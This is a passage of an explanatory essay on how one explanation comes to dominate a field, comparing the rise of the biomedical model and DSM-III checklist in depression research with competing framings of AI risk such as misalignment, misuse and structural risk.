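# How one explanation comes to dominate a field: the history of depression and the framing of AI risk

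## Rival accounts of depression and of AI risk, and how one account comes to dominate

Depression is a condition of lasting low mood or loss of interest, usually with other symptoms such as poor sleep, fatigue and trouble concentrating. Some specialists explain it as a brain disease that clinicians should diagnose by its symptoms and treat medically (the biomedical model). Others attribute it mainly to losses, hardship and lack of support (the social explanation). Still others see low mood as an evolved response that has a function but can misfire (the evolutionary explanation). The biomedical model displaced the social explanation in American psychiatry from about 1980, when the American Psychiatric Association published the third edition of its diagnostic manual (DSM-III). The evolutionary explanation remained marginal.

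One account of depression took over diagnosis, research and treatment, although by 1980 no discovery about the brain had settled which account was right. A discovery did largely settle the cause of general paresis, a form of insanity with progressive paralysis that filled many asylum beds in the nineteenth century. Doctors had long argued over the cause when, in 1913, Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of patients who had died of the disease.

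People who study the risks of artificial intelligence also have several accounts to choose from. Misalignment is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misuse is the risk that people deliberately use AI systems to do harm. Structural risk arises from competition, incentives and institutions around AI, with no single faulty system or malicious user. Each is a framing, a way of presenting a problem that includes only some of its causes and remedies. A framing can become an explanatory framework, a shared account of what causes a problem that also implies how to study it and who should deal with it.

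### One depressed person

In *Problems and Prescriptions in Psychiatric Explanation* (2025), the philosopher Sera Schwarz imagines a patient, Sally, who has been out of work for a year. Suppose Sally also sleeps badly, has lost her appetite, cannot concentrate, feels worthless and takes no pleasure in anything.

A psychiatrist who works within the biomedical model would count Sally's symptoms. The diagnosis of major depressive disorder requires symptoms from at least five of nine groups over at least two weeks, and one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. Sally has exactly five, and her lost job does not affect the count. The sociologist Allan Horwitz and the social work scholar Jerome Wakefield examine the rule in detail in *Two Sides of Depression* (2023). The rule also requires distress or trouble in daily roles, but this excludes nobody because anyone with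 five of the symptoms is sure to meet that condition. The psychiatrist would then look for a cause in the brain and might well prescribe an antidepressant, though many who hold this model also accept social causes and recommend psychotherapy.

According to the social explanation, Sally is reacting to losing her job, and with it her income, status and routine, and she should recover as she finds new work or rebuilds her life in some other way. Help would mean changing her circumstances, or providing support groups and counselling while they stay bad. The psychopharmacologist Donald Klein, whom Horwitz and Wakefield quote, held that a patient in a true depressive episode stays ill even after regaining the job. In principle, then, Sally's return to work would test the two explanations, though too late to help a clinician who has to decide on treatment today. Improvement within weeks of her return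 would support the social explanation, while no change would support the biomedical one.

An evolutionary psychiatrist would ask what low mood is for. *On aims and methods of psychiatry* (Brüne, 2014) compares it with fever and cough, which are unpleasant but often necessary defences. Mild depression may protect people who have lost a social contest, or who cannot escape a conflict, by making them withdraw. Other researchers suggest that low mood helps people give up hopeless goals, or turns their attention to a complicated social problem, and they have not agreed on an answer. Brüne also draws a comparison with smoke detectors, which engineers set to go off easily because a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm. Natural selection may have tuned human defences in the same way. Sally's low mood could then be a defence that is working normally but doing her no good. It could also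 have run out of control, as a fever can, if her defeat has become chronic.

The three camps overlap. Horwitz and Wakefield use evolutionary reasoning to defend the social explanation. They argue that sadness is working as it evolved to when it follows a loss, stays roughly in proportion to it, and fades as life improves. They accept that genuine depressive disorders exist, in which the reaction is too intense or outlasts its cause. They disagree with official diagnosis about where normal sadness ends and disorder begins, and they concede that this boundary is fuzzy.

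### One crash

In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) used the crash as their main example to argue that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse is incomplete.

Commentators at first blamed the crash on the brittle vision systems of self-driving cars. This explanation treats the crash as an accident, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe define as harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways. Their category is wider than misalignment, which concerns a system's aims, and nobody suggested that the car was pursuing an aim of its own. The remedies are similar to those for misalignment, though, in that engineers should make systems easier to interpret and less prone to fail in new conditions.

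Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. An analyst who frames AI risk as misuse would ask who had done wrong with the technology, and would propose ethical rules for engineers or punishment for those responsible. That framing fits this case poorly because no one at Uber wanted the car to hit anybody, while the clearest examples of misuse involve malice, such as faked videos for political disruption or drones that carry explosives.

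The structural question is why competent people made such a choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw an analogy to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off. In their account, the engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Other engineers in the same position might have done the same, so the remedy has to address those pressures through regulation and liability rules that bind every firm.

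The crash suits the argument it was chosen to support, and one case cannot show how much of the risk from AI is structural. But it does show that the framings can agree on the facts. The brake was off, engineers had turned it off, and competition had given them a reason to do so. Changing any of these might have saved the pedestrian.

### True together and still rivals

Biologists have a standard way of sorting out explanations that seem to conflict and do not. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, separated four questions that one can ask about any trait. Randolph Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, arranges them in two pairs. Proximate questions concern how a trait works and how it develops in an individual. Evolutionary questions concern the trait's history across species and how variations in it affected survival and reproduction. A full account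 of fever needs all four: the mechanisms that detect infection and raise body temperature, the way these mechanisms develop, the advantage that fever gives, and its evolutionary past. An answer to one question is no answer to another. Applied to low mood, with answers that Brüne discusses, the scheme looks like this:

| | How the trait came about | What the trait is and does |
|---|---|---|
| **Proximate** | Development: neglect or abuse early in life, together with genetic differences, shapes a person's risk | Mechanism: neurotransmission, brain structure and function |
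| **Evolutionary** | History: other primates and other animals show similar responses to threat | Adaptive significance: withdrawal may protect an individual after defeat or entrapment |

A researcher who finds a difference in the brains of depressed people has filled in the upper right cell but not the lower right one. Brüne complains that psychiatry has made great progress with the top row but has seldom asked about the bottom one.

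*Evobiopsychosocial medicine* applies Tinbergen's four questions at three levels, biological, psychological and social, which gives twelve questions about any illness. The biomedical and social explanations of Sally's depression mostly answer proximate questions, but at different levels, the first about her brain and the second about her life. The evolutionary explanation concerns why people have a capacity for low mood at all, and all three explanations could be right about Sally.

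*Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), an article on human evolution, argues that many scientific disagreements disappear once the parties see that they are answering different questions about the same trait. The dispute over depression is harder to resolve, for two reasons. First, accounts that are compatible as science become rivals when someone has to divide a budget or write a rule. A public funder cannot spend the same dollar on brain imaging and on a trial of help for the unemployed, a trainee psychiatrist has only so many hours of teaching, and a law or an insurance contract has to name what it covers. Second, the accounts disagree about whether Sally has a disorder, even after the different questions are separated. By the official criteria she has one. Horwitz and Wakefield would say she has none if her low mood is a proportionate response to a bad year, however much help she needs.

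Tinbergen's scheme fits AI risk only by analogy, because misalignment, misuse and structural risk do not divide into how and why. They differ more in where along a causal chain the analyst looks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that accident and misuse analyses stop at the last step before the harm, while structural analysis goes further back. As with depression, the accounts compete for a limited number of posts. A government institute that hires machine learning engineers to test models has fewer posts for economists who study competition between AI companies.

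### Five signs of dominance

The dominance of an account shows in a field's official classifications, research funding, training, law or payment rules, and in public belief. The places to look for it differ between depression and AI risk.

| Sign | In depression | In AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Official classifications | The DSM and its criteria | Risk categories in official reports and standards |
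| Research money | Grants from public funders and drug companies | Grants, and the budgets of company safety teams |
| Training | What trainee psychiatrists learn | Courses and fellowships for new researchers |
| Law or payment rules | What insurers reimburse | What statutes and company policies require |
| Public belief | What people think causes depression | Which dangers people have heard of and fear |

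The table deliberately omits what experts say they believe. Schwarz notes that scholars commonly describe psychiatric orthodoxy as biopsychosocial, the view that biological, psychological and social causes combine. Horwitz and Wakefield write that the medical view dominates public discourse. Both can be correct, since clinicians may sincerely believe that depression has many kinds of cause while the forms they fill in have room for only one. Horwitz and Wakefield give the example of American insurers, which often reimburse treatment only if it is medically necessary. This pushes psychiatrists to define disorder as broadly as they can, whatever they think of a given patient's troubles.

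An account can also show some of the five signs without the others. It may win public belief but attract little research money, or enter law before anyone has taught it. None of the five signs measures whether the account is true.

### How accounts win

In the best-known theory of how one account replaces another, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field work within a paradigm, a shared achievement that shows them which problems deserve attention and what counts as a solution. When enough results fail to fit the paradigm, scientists lose confidence in it and the field enters a crisis, which gives a rival paradigm a chance it would not have had before. The rival need not have the better record. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy predicted the positions of the planets no more accurately than Ptolemy's, and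 its first converts adopted it for its promise. So a field that has lost faith in its old account may adopt a new one before the evidence favours it. Kuhn's theory fits psychiatry and AI risk only loosely, however, because neither had a single paradigm to overthrow. Kuhn got the idea of a paradigm partly from a year spent among social scientists, whose open disagreements about which problems and methods were legitimate struck him as unlike anything in physics.

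Kuhn also said rather little about what makes a new approach practical for a working laboratory. The sociologist Joan Fujimura, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), followed the rise of the oncogene theory, which holds that cancer begins when normal genes in a cell turn into cancer genes. She interviewed scientists, administrators and funders and observed work in laboratories up to 1986. She concluded that the theory spread because it came packaged with standard methods for cutting, copying and reading DNA. By 1980 these methods were routine. A manual of laboratory recipes appeared in 1982, and companies sold the enzymes by mail order. One student with no sequencing experience worked out about 1,000 bases of a gene in seven months. The theory's proponents also gave away their probes, the DNA fragments that other laboratories needed to look for oncogenes. One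 group had a technician making and mailing them full time before it handed its stock to a public collection.

With the package, a researcher could set up what Fujimura calls a doable problem, one that the new methods could answer, that needed only equipment the laboratory had or could get cheaply, and whose result would satisfy people who mattered, funders above all. A virologist told her that funders would support only people who promised progress within five years. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 projects worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may be relabelling, since the agency had no oncogene category before 1983 and applicants had good reason to use the new word. But Fujimura found that by 1984 scientists were joining mainly because others had. That year, the journal *Science* still described the evidence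 on human cancers as circumstantial.

The oncogene theory turned out to be largely right. Two of its founders, J. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, won a Nobel Prize in 1989, and drugs that block the products of cancer genes now treat several cancers. A bandwagon therefore does not show that a theory is wrong. Fujimura's study explains how quickly researchers adopt a theory and which questions they drop when they do. A framing of AI risk that comes with experiments a graduate student can finish in a few months would likewise spread faster than one that requires years of work on how companies and states compete.

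Methods need people to promote them. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat intellectual change as a kind of social movement, with a programme, organised supporters, and opponents who stand to lose position. They offer four propositions. A movement is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of their field. It is more likely to succeed if it can get money, jobs and prestige, and if it has places where its members can meet potential recruits over a long period. Its success also depends on presenting its ideas in terms that fit the existing concerns of people in the field.

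The career of the psychoanalyst John Bowlby illustrates the role of allies. Bowlby held that a child's early bond with its caregiver matters for mental health, while his colleagues gave priority to conflict within the mind. By Brüne's account, they almost expelled him, and he turned to ethologists. His idea survived because the ethologists were open to it and their research on monkeys and apes supported it.

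In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Frickel acknowledged that the theory rests on case studies, which by design reveal little about movements in general, and said he wanted comparative work across disciplines and countries. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since funding is both a cause and a result of a movement's success. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, at the time ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation devoted to the risk from misaligned AI, so at least one promoter of an AI framing had read the sociology of how framings succeed.

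How a problem is explained also affects which profession deals with it. The sociologist Andrew Abbott developed a general model of professions from his research on the emergence of psychiatry, and published it in 1988 as *The System of Professions*. In this model, professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to deal with a certain kind of solvable problem, and a social or technical change can reopen the competition. Abbott's own example is ordinary unhappiness. His chapter on it starts with the status of personal problems between 1850 and 1875, covers the "psychiatric revolution" and the rise of psychotherapy, and ends with the surrender of the clergy. The profession with a recognised claim to treat unhappiness changed over this period, though unhappiness itself persisted.

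AI risk shows the same link between diagnosis and expertise. People who worry about misuse look to specialists in other technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, such as biotechnology, while those who worry about accidents look to machine learning scientists and engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both political scientists, wanted to include social scientists and historians as well. Abbott's model predicts that people will favor expertise close to their own, and this applies equally to the engineers, but it is no reason to think Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrong.

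Professionals eventually bring their claims to legislators and voters, who want to know whom to blame and what to do. The political scientist Deborah Stone, in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted in 2022), argued that a difficult condition becomes a public problem only when people stop attributing it to fate and start attributing it to human action. She distinguished four kinds of causal story, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* illustrates. In an accidental story, nobody is to blame, as with floods, fires and some ill health. In an intentional story, someone knowingly does harm, such as a company that puts profit ahead of pollution control. In a mechanical story, people act through machines or fixed routines. In an inadvertent story, deliberate acts have consequences that nobody wanted.

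The explanation people accept affects whom they hold responsible. If Sally's depression is a brain disease, it is most like an accident, in that no one is at fault, and the remedy is treatment. If it follows from a wave of layoffs, employers and governments bear some responsibility. The Uber crash no longer looked like a simple accident after investigators reported that engineers had disabled the brake. Structural accounts of AI risk are at a disadvantage against rival accounts because their central claim is that no single person's conduct made the difference, which leaves legislators without an obvious target.

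These mechanisms all concern support for an account. They do not explain why people who know that causes combine still treat one explanation as pushing out another. Schwarz's answer is that an explanation also implies what kind of problem people face. Suppose a student fails an exam that was entirely about one obscure book by Hegel. She can say that she failed because the exam was all about that book, or because she had not studied it. Both statements describe the same chain of causes, and each is true only because the other is. But the first implies that the exam was badly designed and that she should petition the department, while the second implies that she was badly prepared and should study. The facts alone cannot settle which is the "real problem", because the phrase expresses a judgment about how things ought to have gone. People easily accept that an event has several causes, but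 they find it hard to think of it as having two real problems at once, so when they settle on one, the remedy for the other starts to look like a stopgap.

Sally's case works the same way. People who are told that she is depressed because of a neurotransmitter imbalance learn that her problem is biological, that medication is the proper treatment, and that help finding work is an extra. Psychologists more often attribute this pattern to intuitive beliefs, such as the belief that mind and body are separate. Schwarz doubts that such beliefs explain the judgments of experienced clinicians, who reject them when asked. In one set of experiments, researchers kept reminding clinicians that biological, psychological and environmental causes can overlap, but the clinicians still tended to judge that a disorder with a strong biological basis had a weak psychological and social one. They had no such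 difficulty combining psychological and social causes, which fits Schwarz's theory, since both belong to the familiar vocabulary people use to describe their lives. However, a hidden belief that mind and body are separate would produce much the same result, so these experiments do not decide between the two explanations. Schwarz also leaves open how far the argument applies to explanation within science.

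### The view that better explanations win

Many scientists would say that accounts win mostly because they explain and predict better than their rivals, and that the meetings, grants and manuals follow. Frickel, in the interview with Muehlhauser, calls the belief that the best new ideas drive science common and largely mistaken, though he grants that new ideas are necessary. The scientists' view deserves more credit than he gives it. The bacteriologists' account of general paresis won because they found the bacterium that causes it. The losers of scientific disputes often had professorships, journals and money too, so organisation alone cannot explain who wins.

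Some of the social mechanisms also have scientific merit. A doable problem is one that an experiment can answer, and a standard method lets a second laboratory check the first. DSM-III introduced symptom criteria to make diagnosis more reliable, so that different clinicians would give the same patient the same label. Horwitz and Wakefield do not dispute this aim, but they object that the criteria sacrificed validity for reliability, since clinicians can agree perfectly on a label that mixes disorder with ordinary grief. An account can thus be better than its rivals by one scientific standard and worse by another, so someone has to decide which standard to apply.

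*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog Understanding Society, holds that both reasoned thought and social influences move ideas. That is surely right, but how much each contributes has to be worked out case by case. Timing is one clue, because if the evidence for an account arrived before the money and the rules did, the evidence may have brought them. It also matters what happens when a prediction fails, and whether the losing accounts were ever compared with the winning one. Horwitz and Wakefield say that little research addresses how social conditions produce depressive feelings, because a diagnosis of disorder presumes that the fault lies within the individual. Where that is so, the evidence for a social explanation is thin partly because that explanation lost, and the thin evidence cannot also count as the reason it lost. Comparing framings of AI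 risk is harder still, because the worst outcomes that each framing concerns have not happened, so no one can judge the framings by how well they predicted those outcomes.

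## 1945 to 1980: from several explanations of depression to one checklist

Before the Second World War, American psychiatrists' explanations of mental trouble depended largely on where they worked. Those in state hospitals looked after severely and chronically ill people, and many relied on physical treatments such as electric shock. Those in clinics and private practice saw unhappy or maladjusted people and blamed bad habits, families and neighbourhoods. By the 1930s many clinic psychiatrists had also taken up psychoanalysis, Sigmund Freud's method of tracing symptoms to unconscious conflicts, often from childhood. In *Mental Health's Stalled (Biological) Revolution*, the historian of science Anne Harrington (2023) describes the biological and environmental camps as coexisting uneasily but on fairly equal terms.

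The war upset that balance. Psychiatrists from the clinics treated traumatised soldiers in the field with brief psychotherapy and suggestion. They reported striking recoveries but privately admitted many shortcomings. Their leaders used this record to claim a large role in peacetime. William Menninger, formerly chief psychiatric consultant to the army's surgeon general, headed a group of psychiatrists who wanted to apply their methods to poverty, crime, anti-Semitism and the appeal of authoritarian governments. The group's first report warned against the indiscriminate use of electric shock. By 1958 only about 16 percent of psychiatrists worked in state hospitals, and in 1960, 95 percent of medical schools reported teaching psychoanalytic methods.

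Public money also supported research on the psychological and social causes of mental illness. In 1946 President Truman signed the law creating the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). Its founders chose "mental health" over "mental illness" because they wanted a mission wider than disease. Its first director, Robert Felix, came from public health and had become interested in the disappointments and bad company that drug addicts described to him. In 1952 he asked a psychoanalyst to build up the institute's own research, which came to include a laboratory of socioenvironmental studies. After President Johnson declared a "war on poverty" in 1964, the NIMH put more money into research on how poverty, isolation and racism affect mental health.

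The first two editions of the official diagnostic manual, in 1952 and 1968, also based diagnoses on the causes that psychiatrists then believed in (Sabin and Daniels, 2017, *Seeking Legitimacy for DSM-5*). The 1968 edition described "depressive neurosis" as an excessive reaction to an inner conflict or to an identifiable event, such as a loss. To use that label, a psychiatrist had to consider what had happened to the patient and whether the reaction was out of proportion.

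Still, the social explanation of depression was weaker in these years than the NIMH's projects suggest. Menninger and many of his colleagues believed that most social problems began with psychological deficits in individuals, so treatment for an unemployed patient might focus more on childhood than on work. Social researchers also owed much of their standing in psychiatry to psychoanalysts, which probably made them vulnerable when the analysts lost their own standing.

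### Drugs found by chance

In the 1950s, doctors discovered the first antidepressants while testing drugs for other illnesses. Iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug, made some patients unexpectedly lively. The Swiss psychiatrist Roland Kuhn tried imipramine on patients with schizophrenia before he noticed that it helped patients with depression.

Clinicians adopted the new psychiatric drugs almost at once, but the leaders of the profession did not see them as a reason to give up psychoanalysis. Felix recalled in 1975 that he had been cautious about the drugs because doctors had also hailed shock treatment, insulin and lobotomy as cures, though he had come to think his caution was wrong. In 1956, under pressure from Congress, he agreed to set up a centre to test the drugs. Its staff had to decide when a study needed a placebo group, how long to wait for an improvement and how to measure it, and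 Harrington credits them with largely inventing the methods of psychiatric drug trials. The drugs even became part of the social programme, as President Kennedy's 1963 plan to move patients out of state hospitals and into community care relied on medication to keep them stable.

Meanwhile, physiologists at the National Heart Institute were giving animals reserpine, a tranquilliser, followed by one of the new antidepressants. The animals became sluggish and then energetic as the drugs changed their levels of serotonin and norepinephrine, two chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Julius Axelrod found that nerve cells reabsorb norepinephrine after releasing it and that imipramine blocks this reabsorption. He shared a Nobel Prize in 1970 for this work.

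Joseph Schildkraut, a young psychiatrist at the NIMH, turned these findings into a theory of depression. He later recalled that clinical psychiatrists and laboratory pharmacologists there hardly talked to each other, and that he wrote a review to connect their work. In *The catecholamine hypothesis of affective disorders*, Schildkraut (1965) argued roughly as follows. Reserpine can cause depression, and it depletes the brain's catecholamines, the chemical family that includes norepinephrine. One class of antidepressants raises the amount of norepinephrine in the brain, and the other, which includes imipramine, strengthens its effects. Less norepinephrine therefore goes with low mood, and more of it goes with recovery. So some depressions, and perhaps all of them, may involve a shortage of norepinephrine where it acts in the brain.

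This argument is weakest where it infers the cause of depression from its treatment. Morphine relieves the pain of a broken leg, but a lack of morphine did not cause the pain. Insulin relieves diabetes, and many diabetics do lack insulin, but doctors know this because they can measure insulin in untreated patients. Schildkraut would have needed a similar measurement in depressed people who had taken no drugs. The reserpine example helps a little because the chemical change comes before the depression, but it shows at most that a shortage can cause low mood, not how many cases of depression a shortage explains. A drug that raises norepinephrine might improve the mood of Sally, the unemployed patient, even if losing her job had caused all of her depression.

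The same evidence also fitted a serotonin explanation, because reserpine depletes serotonin too. In Britain, Alec Coppen and two colleagues had reported in 1963 that tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, strengthened the effect of an antidepressant. In *The Biochemistry of Affective Disorders* (1967), Coppen argued that biochemical changes were most important in causing depression and mania, and that a patient would not improve until the brain's chemistry returned to normal.

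Neither man claimed to have proved his case. Schildkraut wrote that nobody could rigorously infer the nature of the illness from drug studies, that the few studies of patients were inconclusive, and that the available data could neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. He recommended the hypothesis as a useful frame of reference. Coppen called the evidence "by no means conclusive" and accepted that psychological and environmental events might start the biochemical changes and keep them going. But he wrote that the study of how environment and biology interact would have to wait until the biochemistry was clearer. That plan is sensible for one laboratory, but if a whole field adopts it, research on unemployment or bereavement has to wait for as long as the biochemistry stays unclear.

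Almost thirty years after the 1965 review, Schatzberg and Schildkraut acknowledged in *Recent Studies on Norepinephrine Systems in Mood Disorders* that many questions remained about norepinephrine's role in depression. In *The Structure of Psychopharmacological Revolutions*, the psychiatrist David Healy (1987) applied Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific change to these hypotheses. He argued that they survived after their first premises were disproved because researchers used them as a paradigm. Schildkraut had modestly claimed that his hypothesis was useful, and usefulness may explain the survival of these hypotheses better than truth would, since researchers can keep organising experiments around a frame of reference whatever the results.

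### The crisis of the 1970s

Trouble within the profession ultimately weakened the psychoanalysts more than the drugs did. One embarrassment was that, in studies from 1949 onwards, two psychiatrists who examined the same patients agreed on a diagnosis hardly more often than chance would predict. Many analysts were unconcerned because they thought conventional diagnosis unhelpful or even harmful to patients. But Sabin and Daniels point to a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched videotapes of the same patients and made very different diagnoses.

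Two years later the psychologist David Rosenhan published a study that publicly embarrassed psychiatrists. Rosenhan reported that he and seven other healthy people had gone to twelve hospitals and complained of voices that said "empty", "hollow" or "thud". All the hospitals admitted them, nearly always with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. They then behaved normally, but the staff kept them for an average of 19 days.

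Critics have since raised serious doubts about this study. Robert Spitzer, the Columbia University psychiatrist who later led the work on DSM-III, objected in 1975 that doctors have no reason to suspect that a person who reports hearing voices is lying. He also noted that the hospitals had discharged the impostors as "in remission", a label that doctors rarely gave to real patients with schizophrenia, which suggests that the staff had noticed something different about them. In *The Great Pretender* (2019), published almost forty years after DSM-III, the journalist Susannah Cahalan compared Rosenhan's own hospital record with his article and found that he had described more alarming symptoms to the admitting doctor than he later reported. Cahalan could trace only two of the other participants. One of them had liked his hospital, and Rosenhan had left that man's data out. She suspected that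 Rosenhan had invented some of the rest.

A dispute over homosexuality raised the question of what a mental disorder is. The manual listed homosexuality as one, and gay, lesbian and bisexual activists picketed the meetings of the American Psychiatric Association (APA). The APA's trustees voted to remove it in December 1973, and the next year about 58 percent of the members who voted in a ballot upheld the decision. Spitzer, who had drafted the proposal, argued that a condition should count as a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or impairs a person's life. Critics of psychiatry could reply that doctors do not usually vote on what counts as a disease.

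The policy of community care was also failing. State hospitals had about 560,000 resident patients in 1955, and by 1977 public mental hospitals had 160,000. State governors used the closures to cut their budgets, but the promised community centres were too few and often short of staff. The drugs controlled symptoms imperfectly, and many discharged patients stopped taking them because of the side effects. By the late 1970s former patients were living in bleak boarding houses, on the streets, in jails or with ageing parents. Psychoanalysts had told many of those parents, especially mothers, that they had made their children ill.

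In the recession of the mid-1970s, Harrington writes, health insurers began to ask why they should pay clinicians who did not seem to practise medicine. Psychoanalysts had no easy answer, because their theory made no sharp distinction between patients and everyone else. *DSM-III and the transformation of American psychiatry* (Wilson, 1993), a history based on the APA's archives and interviews with participants, traces the profession's crisis of legitimacy in the 1970s to the same problem. The broad postwar model combined biological, psychological and social causes but did not clearly separate the well from the ill.

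### From St. Louis to DSM-III

A group at Washington University in St. Louis had been working on such boundaries since the 1950s. Eli Robins, Samuel Guze and George Winokur distrusted psychoanalysis and believed that psychiatry needed stable diagnoses before it could learn anything about causes or treatments. Few of their colleagues agreed. When Robins and others submitted a study of suicide that linked the deaths to specific psychiatric illnesses, the editor of the *American Journal of Psychiatry* struck out nearly all the diagnostic terms. Robins put them back in the footnotes and figure captions.

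The Feighner criteria began as a plan for a literature review. In 1967 John Feighner, then a junior resident, proposed collecting the papers that all the department's residents had to read. The plan grew into about nine months of meetings in Robins's office, and in January 1972 the group published explicit criteria for 14 disorders. For depression they started from a 1957 paper by Walter Cassidy and colleagues, which required a change of mood and six of ten further symptoms. They added guilt to the list and dropped constipation, because most constipated people are not depressed. Many years later, another researcher tracked down Cassidy in retirement and asked why he had chosen six symptoms, and Cassidy replied that it had sounded about right.

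The St. Louis group had not tested its own threshold either, and called all the criteria tentative. But researchers badly needed common definitions, and the paper became one of the most cited in psychiatry. From 1972 Spitzer and his colleague Jean Endicott worked with Robins on an expanded set, the Research Diagnostic Criteria, for a large NIMH study of depression. Spitzer then persuaded the committee revising the APA's manual to use explicit criteria throughout. One member dissented, arguing that such criteria were suitable only for research. The definition of depression changed at each step.

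| Criteria | Mood | Number of symptoms | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feighner, 1972 | Low mood | 5 of 8 others (4 for a "probable" case) | 1 month |
| Research Diagnostic Criteria, 1978 | Low mood or loss of interest | 5 of 8 others (4 for a "probable" case) | 2 weeks (1 for a "probable" case) |
| DSM-III, 1980 | Low mood or loss of interest | 4 of 8 others | 2 weeks |
| DSM since 1987 | Low mood or loss of interest, counted in the total | 5 of 9 in all | 2 weeks |

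Within eight years, the minimum duration had halved, and four additional symptoms, previously enough only for a "probable" case, were enough for a full diagnosis. In assessing which old drug trials could fairly be compared with newer ones, *A Systematic Review of Comparative Efficacy of Treatments and Controls for Depression* describes both earlier sets of criteria as considerably narrower than DSM-III's. Horwitz and Wakefield trace the criteria to studies that aimed to distinguish depression from physical illness in hospital patients, but DSM-III applied them to everyone, including people whose only trouble was a recent loss.

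Later research found no natural boundary at these thresholds. *Boundaries of Major Depression* (1998) reports a twin study in which people with four or fewer symptoms, or with episodes of under two weeks, were also more likely to have further episodes, and their twins were at higher risk of major depression. Most of the measures rose smoothly with the number and length of symptoms, with no jump at five symptoms or at fourteen days. This is evidence against the exact thresholds, but it does not show where better ones would be. It also gives some support to a broad definition, because mild and brief episodes predicted further episodes.

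### How a neutral list favoured one account

DSM-III described itself as neutral about the causes of most disorders and was intended for clinicians of every school. Its criteria for depression do not mention the brain, and a sociologist could apply them as easily as a pharmacologist. The British sociologists George Brown and Tirril Harris had already used a standard interview to identify depressed women for their research on life events.

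In practice, this neutrality about causes weakened the social explanation more than the biological one. A psychiatrist who suspects a fault in the brain loses little if the diagnosis omits the patient's circumstances, but the social explanation depends on those circumstances to distinguish distress from disorder. Horwitz and Wakefield quote a 1959 summary of the older standard, under which a depression was pathological if it had insufficient cause in the patient's recent past, lasted too long or was too severe. DSM-III dropped the question of cause because clinicians could not be relied on to agree on the answer.

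Suppose a machinist named Tom loses his job on 1 March. From the next day, he is sad most of the day, sleeps badly, eats little, feels tired and cannot concentrate, though none of these symptoms is severe. By the standard of 1959, Tom is not ill, because his reaction has an obvious cause and has not lasted long. Under the Feighner criteria, he would have no diagnosis until April, and even then only a "probable" one, because he has only four symptoms besides low mood. Under DSM-III, he has major depression by the middle of March. A clinician could record the layoff on a separate scale for stressful events, but that score did not affect the diagnosis. If Tom starts a new job on 29 March and soon feels like himself again, his record will still show an episode of major depression.

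The DSM-III rule has some merit. A clinician cannot wait to see whether Tom recovers once he has a new job, and if he is at the start of a long illness, early treatment could spare him months of misery. The rule also does not require anyone to prescribe a drug. But it puts Tom in the same category as a patient who has been unable to get out of bed for half a year, so researchers who study the category will study both.

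DSM-III also gave drug manufacturers, regulators and insurers a diagnosis they could count. A drug trial needs a rule for choosing patients so that its results apply to a definable group. Since 1962 American law had also required manufacturers to show that a drug worked for the use they claimed. "Major depression" provided both a rule for choosing patients and a condition the drug could be claimed to treat. Insurers need to know whether a claim concerns an illness, and a coded diagnosis with a fixed threshold is easier to check than an analyst's account of a patient's inner conflicts. Together, the checklist and the trial methods from Felix's centre provided a standard way to pick subjects, a standard way to test them, and results that funders and regulators would accept. This package was much like the one Fujimura found in cancer research.

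A programme to find work for people like Tom could have used the same criteria to choose its participants and measure its results. But health insurers do not pay for jobs, and companies cannot patent them. So the checklist favoured medical treatment partly because of who was in a position to use it. Wilson concludes that DSM-III benefited the profession in some ways but significantly narrowed what psychiatrists looked at.

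### 227 ways to qualify

Sally met the current rule with exactly five of the nine symptoms, the minimum, but other patients can meet it with very different combinations. Every patient must have at least one of the two core symptoms, depressed mood and loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven are change in weight or appetite, disturbed sleep, agitation or slowing down, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble thinking, and thoughts of death or suicide.

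In total, 227 combinations of symptoms qualify. There are 126 ways to have exactly five of the nine symptoms, 84 to have six, 36 to have seven, 9 to have eight and 1 to have all nine, which makes 256. Of these, 29 don't qualify because they include neither core symptom. They draw only on the other seven symptoms, with 21 ways to have five, 7 to have six and 1 to have all seven.

Because the list has only nine symptoms, two patients with five each must share at least one, but they may share only one. For example, one patient could have depressed mood, weight loss, agitation, fatigue and insomnia, while another has loss of interest, guilt, poor concentration, thoughts of death and a tendency to sleep fourteen hours a day. The only item they share is disturbed sleep, and one sleeps too little while the other sleeps too much.

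A category this varied can still be useful. Medical syndromes often have several forms, and Guze argued that cases of a psychiatric disorder, like members of many natural categories, share most of their features even though no single feature is common to all of them. Some of the 227 combinations are also more common than others. But people who meet the rule may not all have the same thing wrong with them. Laboratories compare averages for depressed and healthy brains, so if several different conditions produce these symptoms, a real abnormality in one of them could disappear in the average. The checklist made biological research on depression easier to organise, but it may also have made that research less likely to succeed.

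### Grief, the single exception

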